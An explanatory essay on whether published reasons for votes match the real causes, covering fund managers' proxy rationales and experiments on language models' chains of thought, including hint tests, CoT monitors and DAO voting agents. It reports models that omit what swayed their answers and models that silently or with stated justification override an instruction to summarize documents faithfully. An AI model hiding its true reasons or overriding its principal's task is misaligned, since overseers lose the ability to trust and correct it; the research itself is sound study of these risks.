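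Investors are also more likely to explain votes that depart from their usual pattern. Macciocchi and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each of 652 investors' votes in director elections, then looked for votes that the model predicted wrongly. When an investor supported a director whom the model predicted it would oppose, the chance that it gave a reason rose from 7.5% to about 14.5%, which still left about 85% of these votes unexplained. One investor explained that it supported a director who sat on too many boards because the director exceeded its limit by only one. A client couldn't have worked that out from the investor's policy or from the vote.

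### Do investors gain clients by explaining?

Macciocchi and colleagues found 84 investors that began explaining their votes and kept doing so, but had usable asset figures for only 24. They compared each of the 24 with three investors of similar size in the same country that never gave reasons. Over a window of four years on either side of the change, the assets of the 24 grew by about 38% relative to the comparison group.

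This is weak evidence that reasons attract money. The result is no longer statistically significant once the calculation allows for the close relationship between an investor's assets in successive years, and the whole gain came from investors that started before 2019. The growth may also have come first, since a growing manager can afford to hire people to write reasons. Macciocchi and colleagues do not claim that disclosure caused it. Survey respondents were neutral, on average, about whether giving reasons had increased their assets.

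### Do the reasons fit the votes?

A fund manager could publish reasons that suit its image and vote on other grounds. *Voting Rationales* (Michaely, Rubio and Yi, 2024) calls this "rationale-washing" and looks for it in 394,524 reasons that 251 investors gave for opposing directors. Two of the researchers sorted 1,438 examples by hand, and a language model trained on these sorted the rest into 12 topics. Lack of independence made up 21.2% of the reasons and lack of diversity 17.7%. Investors rarely mentioned the company's performance.

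The complaints were mostly accurate, in that boards with fewer women received a larger share of complaints about diversity. But an accurate complaint may not have affected the investor's vote. Michaely and colleagues therefore compared investors that mentioned a topic often with those that mentioned it rarely. If the stated reasons are sincere, the first group's votes should depend more on that feature of the board. For every additional 10 percentage points of women on a board, opposition fell by about 2.7 points more among investors that often cited diversity than among the others. The researchers found similar patterns for long-serving directors, directors with too many board seats, and chief executives who also chair the board. They found none for independence, perhaps because investors define it differently.

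Michaely and colleagues conclude that rationale-washing is not widespread. Their findings are good evidence of investors' general priorities but weak evidence of the reason for any single vote. A fund that usually opposes boards with few women might oppose one director over a failed merger but cite diversity, because that complaint is also true and causes less trouble. Comparing votes on boards with fewer and more women resembles a counterfactual test, but those boards also differ in other ways.

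Investors that follow a proxy adviser's recommendations at least 99% of the time are probably repeating the adviser's reasons too. On a scale where 1 means that two investors cite the same topics at a meeting, followers of ISS averaged 0.96 and followers of Glass Lewis 0.99, compared with 0.44 for investors in general. A published reason about a director's independence may accurately describe why ISS objected, but the investor voted that way because ISS recommended it.

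Michaely and colleagues also hid 10% of the published reasons and guessed that each matched the one given by the investor with the most similar voting record on the same director. Accuracy averaged 0.90, but the F1-score, a stricter measure that gives no credit for correctly leaving out a topic, was only 0.60. So outsiders can often guess what an investor will write without knowing anything about its deliberations.

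### Do companies respond?

Boards seem to act on stated reasons. Michaely and colleagues found that strong opposition to directors predicted that a company would add women to its board only when it was combined with complaints about diversity. At companies where 12% of votes went against directors, women's share of seats after two years rose 3.7 percentage points more if all the complaints were about diversity than if none were. That is roughly one extra woman for every three boards of ten people. Companies also responded to complaints about long tenure, directors with too many board seats and chief executives who chaired the board, but the share of independent directors did not change.

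The link remained at meetings where ISS had not raised the concern, so boards were not simply reacting to ISS. Companies that addressed every concern investors had raised also faced 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points less opposition the following year, compared with average opposition of 10%.

These findings are associations, and they could reflect complaints that investors also made in private. Michaely and colleagues think private meetings are too rare to explain the pattern. Results were less encouraging in Korea, where the study *Voice without influence?* found that global investors' published reasons had limited influence on large companies, though smaller ones made greater cuts in emissions.

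In all these cases, the investor's reasons for its votes help make the company's directors accountable to shareholders, because the board can learn from them what it must change to win back votes. The reasons do much less to make the fund manager accountable to its clients, and the only evidence on clients is the small survey and the 24 investors whose assets grew. Applicants could likewise learn from a voting agent's rationale how to win its vote, while the people it votes for take little notice.

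### Announcing votes before the meeting

Most managers publish their reasons after the meeting. Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund of about $1.8 trillion, publishes them beforehand. It announced in 2015 that it would start disclosing its voting intentions and justifications, according to Board Agenda's *Investor giants fresh focus on governance* (2015). In 2021 it extended advance disclosure to every company it owns shares in, and now announces its votes five days before each meeting. Board Agenda's *NBIM set to publish voting intentions five days before company AGMs* (2020) put the number of voting decisions at up to 12,000 a year.

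*Leading by Example* (Fahlenbrach, Rudolf and Wegerich, 2026) measures how NBIM's announcements of its votes affect other shareholders. Shareholders usually have to submit their votes before the meeting, and the deadline varies for administrative reasons unrelated to NBIM. Other shareholders can therefore still change their votes after NBIM's announcement at some meetings but not at others. When they could react to NBIM's opposition, their votes against management rose by an average of 2.8 percentage points. Wegerich works for NBIM, but the comparison does not depend on the fund's opinion of its influence.

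Each additional percentage point of opposition to a director raised the probability that the director would leave within two years by 2.1%. Investors seem to welcome NBIM's objections, since *The Value of Dissent* (2025) found unusually high share returns when the fund announced that it would oppose management on a close vote.

It is harder to tell whether the written reasons matter. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found a larger effect when NBIM gave richer or more subjective reasons, and more than twice the effect when its staff had assessed the proposal themselves instead of applying a guideline automatically. But NBIM probably writes more about difficult proposals, and those are where other investors would learn most from its vote alone. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Early Release of Voting Positions and Engagement*, which summarizes a study of 174,000 proposals at US companies, supports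 this explanation. NBIM's announcements had more influence when the vote required analysis of the particular company than when its published policy already made the vote predictable, for example because a chief executive also chaired the board.

Storebrand Asset Management's *Ownership without influence?* announced that the firm had adopted the same five-day notice in early 2024, and listed influence over other shareholders among the aims of the notice. Advance notice could also help principals. If a voting agent published its intended vote and reason five days early, a token holder could point out a mistake, such as a misread budget, or withdraw her delegation before the vote counted.

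### Prat's case against showing every decision

The economist Andrea Prat showed in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005) that watching an expert's decisions can make those decisions worse. In Prat's model, a principal employs an expert and wants to know how able she is, and the expert wants to seem able. Seeing whether her decision turned out to be right encourages her to be right, but seeing what she decided may encourage her to do whatever an able expert would probably do, even when her own evidence favors a different choice.

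A simplified example shows the temptation agents face when the principal sees only their actions. Suppose the right choice is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. Half the agents are able and always know which is right. The other half are weak and receive a signal that is correct 75% of the time. Each agent knows which kind she is.

Able agents choose A 70% of the time. Weak agents who follow their signals choose A 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25). If a principal initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is able, she raises that estimate to about 54% after seeing A or lowers it to about 43% after seeing B.

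A weak agent receives a correct signal for B 22.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.75) and a wrong one 17.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.25). When she receives a signal for B, B is therefore right with probability 0.5625 (0.225 / 0.4). Choosing B would serve the principal best, but choosing A would do more for her reputation.

Weak agents cannot all give in to this temptation, because they would then always choose A, and choosing B would prove that an agent was able. The incentives to choose A and B balance when weak agents ignore a quarter of their signals for B, because they then choose A 70% of the time, just as able agents do. This lowers weak agents' accuracy only slightly, from 75% to 73.75%, but the principal can no longer learn anything about an agent's ability from her choices.

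If the principal also learns which choice was right, the temptation disappears. Able agents never make mistakes in this example, so one error proves that an agent is weak, while a correct choice raises her reputation to about 57%. An agent with a signal for B can expect a reputation of about 32% (0.5625 × 57%) if she chooses B and 25% if she chooses A.

Prat's own model differs from this example. The agent does not know how able she is, and the principal sees the consequence of her action throughout the main analysis. Prat asks whether the principal should also see the action itself. Seeing the action can do harm even when the principal sees the consequence, if able agents are much better at recognizing one situation than another.

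His numerical example can be retold as a vote on mergers. Half of all mergers are bad. An able analyst always recognizes a bad merger, but can only guess when the merger is good. A weak analyst guesses every time. Half of analysts are able. If analysts followed their signals, a client who saw both the vote and the result would estimate the chance that an analyst was able as follows:

| Analyst's vote | The merger was bad | The merger was good |
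|---|---|---|
| Against | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| In favour | 0 | 1/2 |

Voting against the merger never looks worse than voting for it, and sometimes looks better, so an analyst will vote against it even when their signal favours it. Once all analysts do this, they are right only half the time, and the client learns nothing about their ability. If the client saw only whether each vote was right, analysts would follow their signals and be right 62.5% of the time.

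Prat also considered principals who see consequences only some of the time. The more likely they are to see consequences, the safer it is for them to see actions too. He inferred that an action, or the intention to take it, should stay secret until its consequences are known. NBIM announces its votes before then, and it may take years to find out whether opposing a director was right, if anyone ever does. The research on its announcements measures how other investors reacted, so it doesn't rule out that NBIM's own votes have become more conventional.

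Prat's model doesn't include written reasons, but they could change its result. If the weak agent with a signal for B can show the principal the evidence, choosing B unexpectedly need not damage the agent's reputation. Investors seem to use reasons this way when they oppose management or depart from their usual policy. But the principal must be able to check the evidence. If she judges only how convincing the reason sounds, the agent can choose A and write a good case for it.

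### When the argument applies to a voting agent

The operator of a language model may have a career to protect, even though the model does not. JPMorgan wants clients to trust the votes it casts with Proxy IQ, and Jedda hoped that others besides the Web3 Foundation would delegate to Cybergov. If token holders judge each vote on the day it appears, an operator has a reason to make the agent vote the way people expect a good delegate to. The operator might tell the agent to oppose any unusual request, or try several models and keep the one whose votes cause the fewest complaints.

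This requires that the operator can steer the votes and that voters' opinion of those votes affects the operator's income or standing. The second condition was weak for Cybergov and Event Horizon. Neither lost voting power because of its votes on particular proposals, so voting more conventionally would not have helped them keep it.

Prat's expert sees her evidence about a proposal before choosing whether to ignore it, whereas an operator usually writes the agent's instructions before the proposal arrives. He can make the agent more cautious in general, but he cannot suppress its verdict on a particular grant unless he can run it privately first and adjust the prompt. He may also know from test runs how good the agent is. Prat found that experts who know something about their own ability conform less, though his main results still hold.

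Publishing the prompt and inputs reduces the problem, because Prat's expert can ignore her evidence only while nobody else sees it. An instruction to vote with the majority would be obvious in a public prompt, and anyone with access to the same model could remove it and run the vote again. A preference for safe votes would be much harder to spot if the operator introduced it through the choice of model, because the prompt would look the same and the model could give a sensible reason for every vote.

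## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons match its decision

Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasons match what changed its answer by asking it the same question again with one fact changed. Michaely and colleagues could not do this with fund managers' votes, so they had to compare investors with one another. Most tests of models use exam questions, though a few use loan applications, job candidates or pairs of texts.

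### The hint test

In the standard experiment, a researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question, for example about chemistry, and records its answer, say B. The researcher then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably caused the change. The researcher then reads the model's chain of thought. If it gives chemical reasons for C and never mentions the professor, it has left out the probable cause of the change.

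Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always the first option. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the first option for the new question too. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern, and when it led them to a wrong answer, they still argued for that answer in detail.

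In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that a rationale is complete.

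Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 academic and professional questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints. An answer counted as influenced if it changed to the option the hint named. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. The table omits the sixth hint, a rearrangement of the options, which changed few answers.

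| Hint | What the model read | Influenced answers | Share acknowledging the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the question list this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
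| Unethical information | Someone found this answer through unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers it influenced. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate, which was 56.3% for one model with 32 billion parameters and 81.0% for another. An operator therefore can't get informative rationales just by choosing a bigger model.

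The 30% rate covers only the answers that changed, so it does not mean that 30% of these models' reasons are false. Across the five hints in the table, the models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of 29,880 runs (5 × 498 × 12). In 3,115 of those, or about 10% of all runs, the model did not acknowledge the hint in its chain of thought. Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, since a model can change its answer after any change of wording.

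The models least often acknowledged the two hints that most resemble what a voting agent reads. A respected delegate's forum post is much like the professor's opinion, and an agent that can see its own earlier votes receives something like the consistency hint. If an operator showed a model its first verdict before a re-vote, the model might repeat the verdict and give new reasons for it.

### The thinking text and the published answer

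A reasoning model produces a thinking text and then an answer, and a published rationale usually comes from the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer, and searched both texts for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". The words appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. Someone who read only the answers would have found these words in about a third of the cases.

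The gap varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the hint in its thinking text but not in its answer in 19.6% of cases, compared with 93.0% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers contained any of the words.

The true gap may be smaller. The search counted "consistent" and "source" as signs of certain hints, and a long thinking text may contain these common words by chance. Young's prompt also asked the models to select an option but not to give reasons, so some answers had little room to mention a hint.

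In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked models for reasons, as a voting agent's prompt does. Six models chose the better of two texts and gave a short justification. The researchers added invented labels, such as a date of 1950 on one text and 2025 on the other, then swapped the labels and asked again. When the texts were answers to factual questions, GPT-4o chose a text 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and none of its reasons mentioned the date. For Claude 3 Haiku judging creative writing, the difference was 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the date either.

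The date appeared in 46% of Gemma 3's reasons and 57% of Qwen3's on factual questions, but in only 0% and 5% on creative writing, where the label still moved their choices by around 30 points. Judging a funding proposal is more like judging a story than checking a fact, because there is no answer key. However, these models are older, and a date can be a fair consideration in a vote. For example, a budget written before a fall in DOT's price deserves less trust than a recent one.

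Marioriyad and colleagues asked the models to give their choice before their reason. None of the six was a reasoning model, so the written reason could not have influenced the choice. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) had models vote yes or no on policy proposals on behalf of people described in short biographies, and its prompt asked for the reason before the vote. When new instructions changed a vote, the reason changed too, but that would happen whether the reason led to the vote or the model settled on the vote first and then found a reason to match.

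### Applications that differ in one sentence

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on decisions closer to funding decisions: whether to approve job candidates, loans and university applicants. A language model read a sample of the applications and suggested features that might affect the outcome. For each feature, it wrote instructions for producing two versions of an application, one that emphasized the feature and one that removed it. The researchers counted a feature as an unstated influence if it shifted approvals by a statistically significant amount and the models cited it in at most 30% of responses where the two versions received different decisions.

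One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one applicant, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, explaining that good credit outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Either explanation would have satisfied a reader who saw it alone, since the ratio was real and relevant to a loan.

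Two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often, but seldom cited tone as a reason. People from many countries apply for funding from a DAO's treasury, and their English varies. A voting agent with the same tendency would favour applicants who write polished English, while citing budgets and milestones in its rationales.

Shifts of this size leave most decisions unchanged, so the stated reasons may fit those decisions well. The shifts matter in close cases, and they add up if an agent votes on hundreds of proposals. The search also misses any feature that nobody thinks to test. To check their method, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide that it was doing so. The method detected 85% of these planted biases.

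Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models did, sometimes only to dismiss them as irrelevant. The researchers counted these dismissals as mentions. That rule is sensible for finding factors that the text omits, but a model could pass the test by denying a real influence. A principal should therefore check statements such as "we gave no weight to the team's reputation."

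### Deleting steps from the reasoning

Hint tests are used to find causes that are missing from a model's reasoning. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested whether the reasons that are present affect the answer. They had 16 models write out their reasoning in steps, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded how often the answer changed, a share they called the necessity of the steps. The table gives this share for six of the models when deciding whether a film review is positive and when solving arithmetic word problems.

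| Model | Film reviews | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 1.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% |

A low figure can mean that a model doesn't need written steps, or that it needs them but doesn't depend on any single one. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the arithmetic problems when it had to answer at once and 96% when it could write out steps, yet deleting any one step rarely changed the answer. Claude Opus classified reviews no better with written steps than without them, so Basu and Chakraborty describe its reasoning on that task as decoration.

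The deletion test can also give a low score to reasons that did influence the vote. Suppose an agent votes against a grant because the budget is too high, the team has missed earlier deadlines, and the software already exists. If any two of these objections would be enough, deleting one won't change the vote, even though all three counted. A low necessity score is therefore stronger evidence that the reasons overlap than that they are false.

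The models depended more on their reasoning when the evidence conflicted. Basu and Chakraborty wrote some reviews with a single cue and others with opposing cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Necessity (the share of deletions that changed the model's answer) rose from 3% to 35% for Claude Opus, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B. Even with opposing cues, at least 65% of deletions left these three models' answers unchanged. Contested grants usually have points on both sides, so a model's written reasons may matter more in those decisions than in obvious ones.

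Asking a model for better explanations may not make them match its decisions more closely. When Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary, it wrote more steps, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to explain a decision by editing the text until the decision would change. One kind of prompt made these edits look more like human explanations but less likely to change the model's own decision.

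In the deletion study, GPT-OSS-120B answered 62% of medical questions with a single letter and no explanation, which may be why none of its answers in Young's study mentioned a hint.

*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) tested separately whether a model's conclusion follows from its reasoning and whether its action matches its conclusion. In simulated poker, models reasoned about their hand, stated a conclusion such as "fold", and then acted. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its stated conclusion 0.7% of the time, and DeepSeek-Reasoner 1.4%. More often, the conclusion did not follow from the reasoning. When Haiku misapplied a rule it had just stated, it erred towards the cautious choice 99.5% of the time.

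If voting agents behave similarly, an agent whose rationale ends by recommending a vote against a proposal will nearly always vote against it, so a reader learns little by checking that the two match. She learns more by checking whether the recommendation follows from the reasons above it, which doesn't require access to the model. Abstentions also deserve suspicion. If the rationale states a rule under which the proposal qualifies and the agent abstains anyway, the abstention may be a mistake.

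### The dispute over measurement

DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 39% of cases in Chen's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies judged the texts differently, and the model may have changed between them. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) tested the effect of the judging method by applying three methods to the same 10,276 chains of thought. The faithfulness rate was 74.4% with a search for set phrases, 82.6% when a panel of three models judged the cases remaining after that search, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the sole judge. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgments.

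The methods disagreed most about the hint that gave a professor's opinion. The panel method counted 97.3% of those chains of thought as faithful, and Claude counted 53.9%. Only the panel method counted the text as faithful in 883 cases, and only Claude did in 2. The phrase search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's view. If a chain of thought notes that a professor favours C, works through the chemistry and arrives at C, it has mentioned the hint, but a reader can't tell whether the hint affected the answer.

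The same ambiguity would arise if a rationale mentioned that several large delegates support a proposal and then discussed only the budget. The mention is still useful to a principal because it gives her something to test. But an operator who advertises that its model is "90% faithful" has told her very little unless it explains how it calculated that figure.

Other researchers dispute that a model's explanation is unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that a model performs many operations in parallel, so any readable account must omit some of them. An account that leaves out the hint may therefore be incomplete without being false. When models were allowed to write more, they mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time in some settings. The paper also found that some hints changed the answer through the chain of thought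 even though the text never mentioned them.

That could happen in a vote if, for example, a forum post complaining about a proposal's costs led an agent to study the budget closely. Suppose the agent finds that the budget counts one salary twice and votes against the proposal. Its rationale cites the error but not the post. The stated reason is true and did produce the vote, although the agent might have missed the error without the post. Most principals wouldn't mind this omission, but they would mind if a sentence about religion had changed a loan decision, as in Arcuschin's example. So how much a rationale omits matters less than whether the principal would have objected to the omitted factor.

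METR, which evaluates AI systems, raised a different objection in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), arguing that the hints in the earlier tests were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. METR gave models math problems they could not solve on their own, along with clues to the answers, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decode, such as an email saying that the answer was 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser.

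METR examined 21,272 runs in which the models could not have used the clue without writing out steps, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than Chen's because a chain of thought passes if it shows all the arithmetic in the clue, even if it attributes the numbers to a dream. METR argues that a monitor needs enough information to notice what happened, which a false story with the right arithmetic provides.

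METR also built an automatic detector that read the chain of thought without seeing the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of those that did not. If 10 of a DAO's 1,000 votes depended on a hidden clue, a detector with these rates would typically catch all 10 but also wrongly flag about 38 others. The DAO could use the flags to choose which votes to rerun, but a flag alone would not be enough evidence to accuse an operator.

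*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. When given simple hints, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option with no hint. The smallest increase for any model was 3 points. When the hints required calculation, no model's increase exceeded 5 points. The samples were small, at 60 questions per model.

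However, which tasks are simple and which are difficult depends on the model. Most of the models Dhoot tested needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, they may be able to do more of the reasoning behind a vote without writing it down.

### Which votes need written reasoning?

A model can decide some governance votes with almost no reasoning. The title of Polkadot referendum 1714 included a request to disregard the referendum, so a model could decide its vote from the title alone. An agent could also follow a well-known delegate or reject any team it doesn't recognize. These shortcuts resemble simple hints, and a model can use them without mentioning them.

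Other votes require calculation. An agent might have to work out whether three years of payments would stay within a budget if DOT lost half its value, or whether a new quorum rule would have changed the results of past votes. METR's findings suggest that the chain of thought would show most of this work, but an operator may publish only the answer. The suppliers of many closed models give operators at most a summary of the chain of thought, so those operators could not publish the original.

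Most large spending proposals need both calculation and judgement. A model may add up the costs openly, find that the case is close, and then lean towards a team with a famous name. The arithmetic would be complete and correct, but the rationale could attribute the choice to value for money. In the loan decisions, the model likewise stated the debt ratio accurately each time but weighed it differently. METR's result gives good reason to trust the calculations in a chain of thought, but much weaker reason to trust its account of how the model resolved a close call.

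### Models that override an instruction

A voting agent can also depart from what its principal asked. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with a simpler task, summarizing a document. They use "faithful" to mean true to the document, not true to the cause of a decision. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which the model agreed with in one version and disagreed with in the other. The model was supposed to report the document's claim in both cases.

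All the models with safety or preference training were less faithful to the documents they disagreed with. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported 66.7% of those documents accurately, 32.3 percentage points lower than in the other version. Some models reversed a document's claim without saying so. One version of the Tulu 3 model did this with 46.9% of the documents on sensitive subjects.

The researchers then asked three models to reason before summarizing, and classified what they wrote. In 65.1% of cases, Claude argued that the document was misinformation and declined to report it as written, a pattern the researchers call rationalized override. GPT-4o's most common failure was silent override, in which it reasoned about the document's structure and style but never about whether its claim was true. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned neutrally and reported the claim in 81.3% of cases.

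Zahraei and colleagues consider Claude's pattern especially dangerous because a monitor sees responsible-looking reasoning and may not notice that the model has abandoned its task. For the principal of a voting agent, GPT-4o's pattern seems worse. If the operator published the reasoning, the principal could at least see that Claude had refused her instruction and object, whereas GPT-4o's reasoning would give her no sign that anything had changed.

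This problem probably affects few treasury votes, because the largest gaps came from documents with false or harmful claims. On political, historical and unsettled scientific questions, every model that summarized without reasoning first was faithful at least 86.6% of the time. The risk is higher when a user tells her agent to support something that developers train models to resist, such as a campaign based on a false health claim. The risk also exists when one model prepares material for others, as Cybergov's neutral model did.

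### Decisions that agents make together

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to a group decision. They paired 800 agents, all based on Llama-3.3-70B, in a game about gathering food. Each agent chose one of nine places, with those farther out offering more food but a greater risk of capture by a predator. The pair went to the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Each agent then divided the credit or blame between itself and its partner. The researchers compared the agents with 764 people who had played the same game.

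Both people and agents moved towards their partners' choices. People who gave more weight to their partner's results also divided credit and blame less selfishly, with a correlation of −0.25. For agents, the correlation was −0.15, and it fell to −0.04, indistinguishable from zero, once the researchers controlled for how far apart the partners' choices were. An agent's account of who was responsible was therefore almost unrelated to how far it had compromised. Okada and colleagues warn against relying on such self-reports for oversight.

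That warning goes somewhat beyond this evidence. Even among people, a correlation of −0.25 means one measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The experiment used a single model, and dividing up blame is a different task from explaining a choice. The experiment is most relevant to agents that bargain or debate before voting. If one of them claimed to have given up a lot to reach agreement, a principal would do better to compare its opening position with its final vote than to rely on the claim.

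*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) studies agents that negotiate repeatedly. Assessors compare each agent's votes with its public rationales and known priorities, then calculate the share of votes that contradict them. An agent with fewer than three votes gets a neutral score of 0.5. A DAO could do the same with published records, without access to the model. This would catch an agent that keeps objecting to marketing costs while approving them, but not one that chooses its vote on other grounds and then writes a reason to fit.

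### From exam questions to proposals

No known study has run a hint test on the published rationales of a working voting agent. Such an agent would probably leave influences out of its rationales, because models from several developers did so when explaining exam answers, literary judgments and loan decisions. This also happens when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

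The percentages do not carry over to grant decisions. An exam question has a right answer, which a capable model will keep giving unless the hint is strong. A model that is close to evenly split between funding and rejecting a proposal might be swayed by a weaker hint. But a proposal contains pages of relevant material, so one line about a professor may have less influence than it does in an exam question. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

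Deciding which influences are improper is also harder. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim about the result of an earlier screening could change an AI judge's verdict, even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. But suppressing this effect also removed some helpful corrections. Similarly, a voting agent that ignored every forum comment would not be misled by false ones, but it would also miss a comment pointing out that a budget didn't add up.

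*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) found a weak positive correlation between models' scores and those of expert reviewers. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on documents for six proposals, into which the researchers had introduced flaws. The models fairly reliably detected changes to the funder's call that made it no longer match the proposal, but they largely missed passages that had been made unclear. A rationale that doesn't mention a vague work plan may therefore leave it out because the model didn't detect the vagueness. The omission would then be faithful, since vagueness played no part in the decision, but the decision could still be a bad one.

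*Loyal Agents* (2026) describes an agent that made a bad decision but reported its reason accurately. The agent had to decide whether to buy a financial product, refer the decision to a compliance team or decline. It bought the product, and the only reason it gave was that three allocations remained that quarter. The seller had invented that claim to hurry the agent. A principal who read the reason before the purchase went through would have known which claim to check.

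## Three ways to tie a published reason to the vote

A DAO could calculate each vote from scores that the voting agent publishes, rerun the agent after changing the facts behind its stated reason, or hold the operator to an enforceable duty to explain, as European courts already do for certain automated decisions. A longer rationale alone would not be enough for a token holder who suspects that the stated reason did not determine the vote.

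### Calculating the vote from published scores

Jansen and Verdot (2025), in *QOC DAO*, propose that DAOs vote by a method called Question-Option-Criteria (QOC), which comes from research on how designers record the reasons for their choices. A decision starts with a question, such as whether to fund a project, and a list of possible answers, called options. Participants choose criteria, give each one a weight of up to 100, and score from 0 to 100 how well each option serves each criterion. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the weight of the criterion:

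S(option) = Σ weight of criterion × option's score on that criterion

The option with the highest total wins. Most DAO votes ask whether to approve a single proposal, so Jansen and Verdot suggest always using the same question and the same two options, yes and no. The DAO would also fix the criteria and weights in advance, leaving only the scoring for each vote.

Suppose a team asks a treasury to pay for a developer conference, and a voting agent gives these scores:

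| Criterion | Weight | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecosystem benefit | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Technical feasibility | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| Financial sustainability | 30 | 20 | 90 |

The total for yes is 50 × 80 + 20 × 70 + 30 × 20, or 6,000. The total for no is 50 × 30 + 20 × 50 + 30 × 90, or 5,200, so the agent votes yes. If the DAO had moved 10 points of weight from ecosystem benefit to financial sustainability, the same scores would give yes 5,400 and no 5,800, and the agent would vote no.

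A token holder can therefore see where she disagrees. She may accept every score and still think the DAO puts too little weight on its savings. But the DAO has to fix the weights before anyone sees the scores, because an operator who could set the weights afterwards could often choose the result.

Without access to the model, anyone can check that the vote follows from the scores, but not why the model gave each score. Suppose the agent gave financial sustainability a 20 because it did not recognize the team, but in its explanation pointed out that nobody had planned how to fund next year's conference. With the second set of weights, a score of 31 instead of 20 would have turned the no into a yes, by 5,840 to 5,800. A small hidden influence on one score can therefore decide the vote even when the arithmetic is correct.

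A model could also choose a vote first and then pick scores that produce it. The operator could make this harder by having the model score each criterion in a separate run, without showing it the weights or the other scores.

Averaging the scores of several participants can also approve a proposal that all of them opposed. In the general version of the method, participants also choose their own weights, and the formula multiplies each criterion's average weight by its average score. Suppose Ana gives cost a weight of 90 and benefit a weight of 10. On cost she scores yes at 40 and no at 60, and on benefit she scores yes at 90 and no at 10. Her totals are 4,500 for yes and 5,500 for no. Ben uses the same numbers with cost and benefit exchanged, so he also prefers no. Their average weights are 50 and 50, and their average scores on both criteria are 65 for yes and 35 for no. The formula approves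 the proposal by 6,500 to 3,500, although both opposed it. Fixing the weights in advance, as Jansen and Verdot suggest for DAOs, prevents this.

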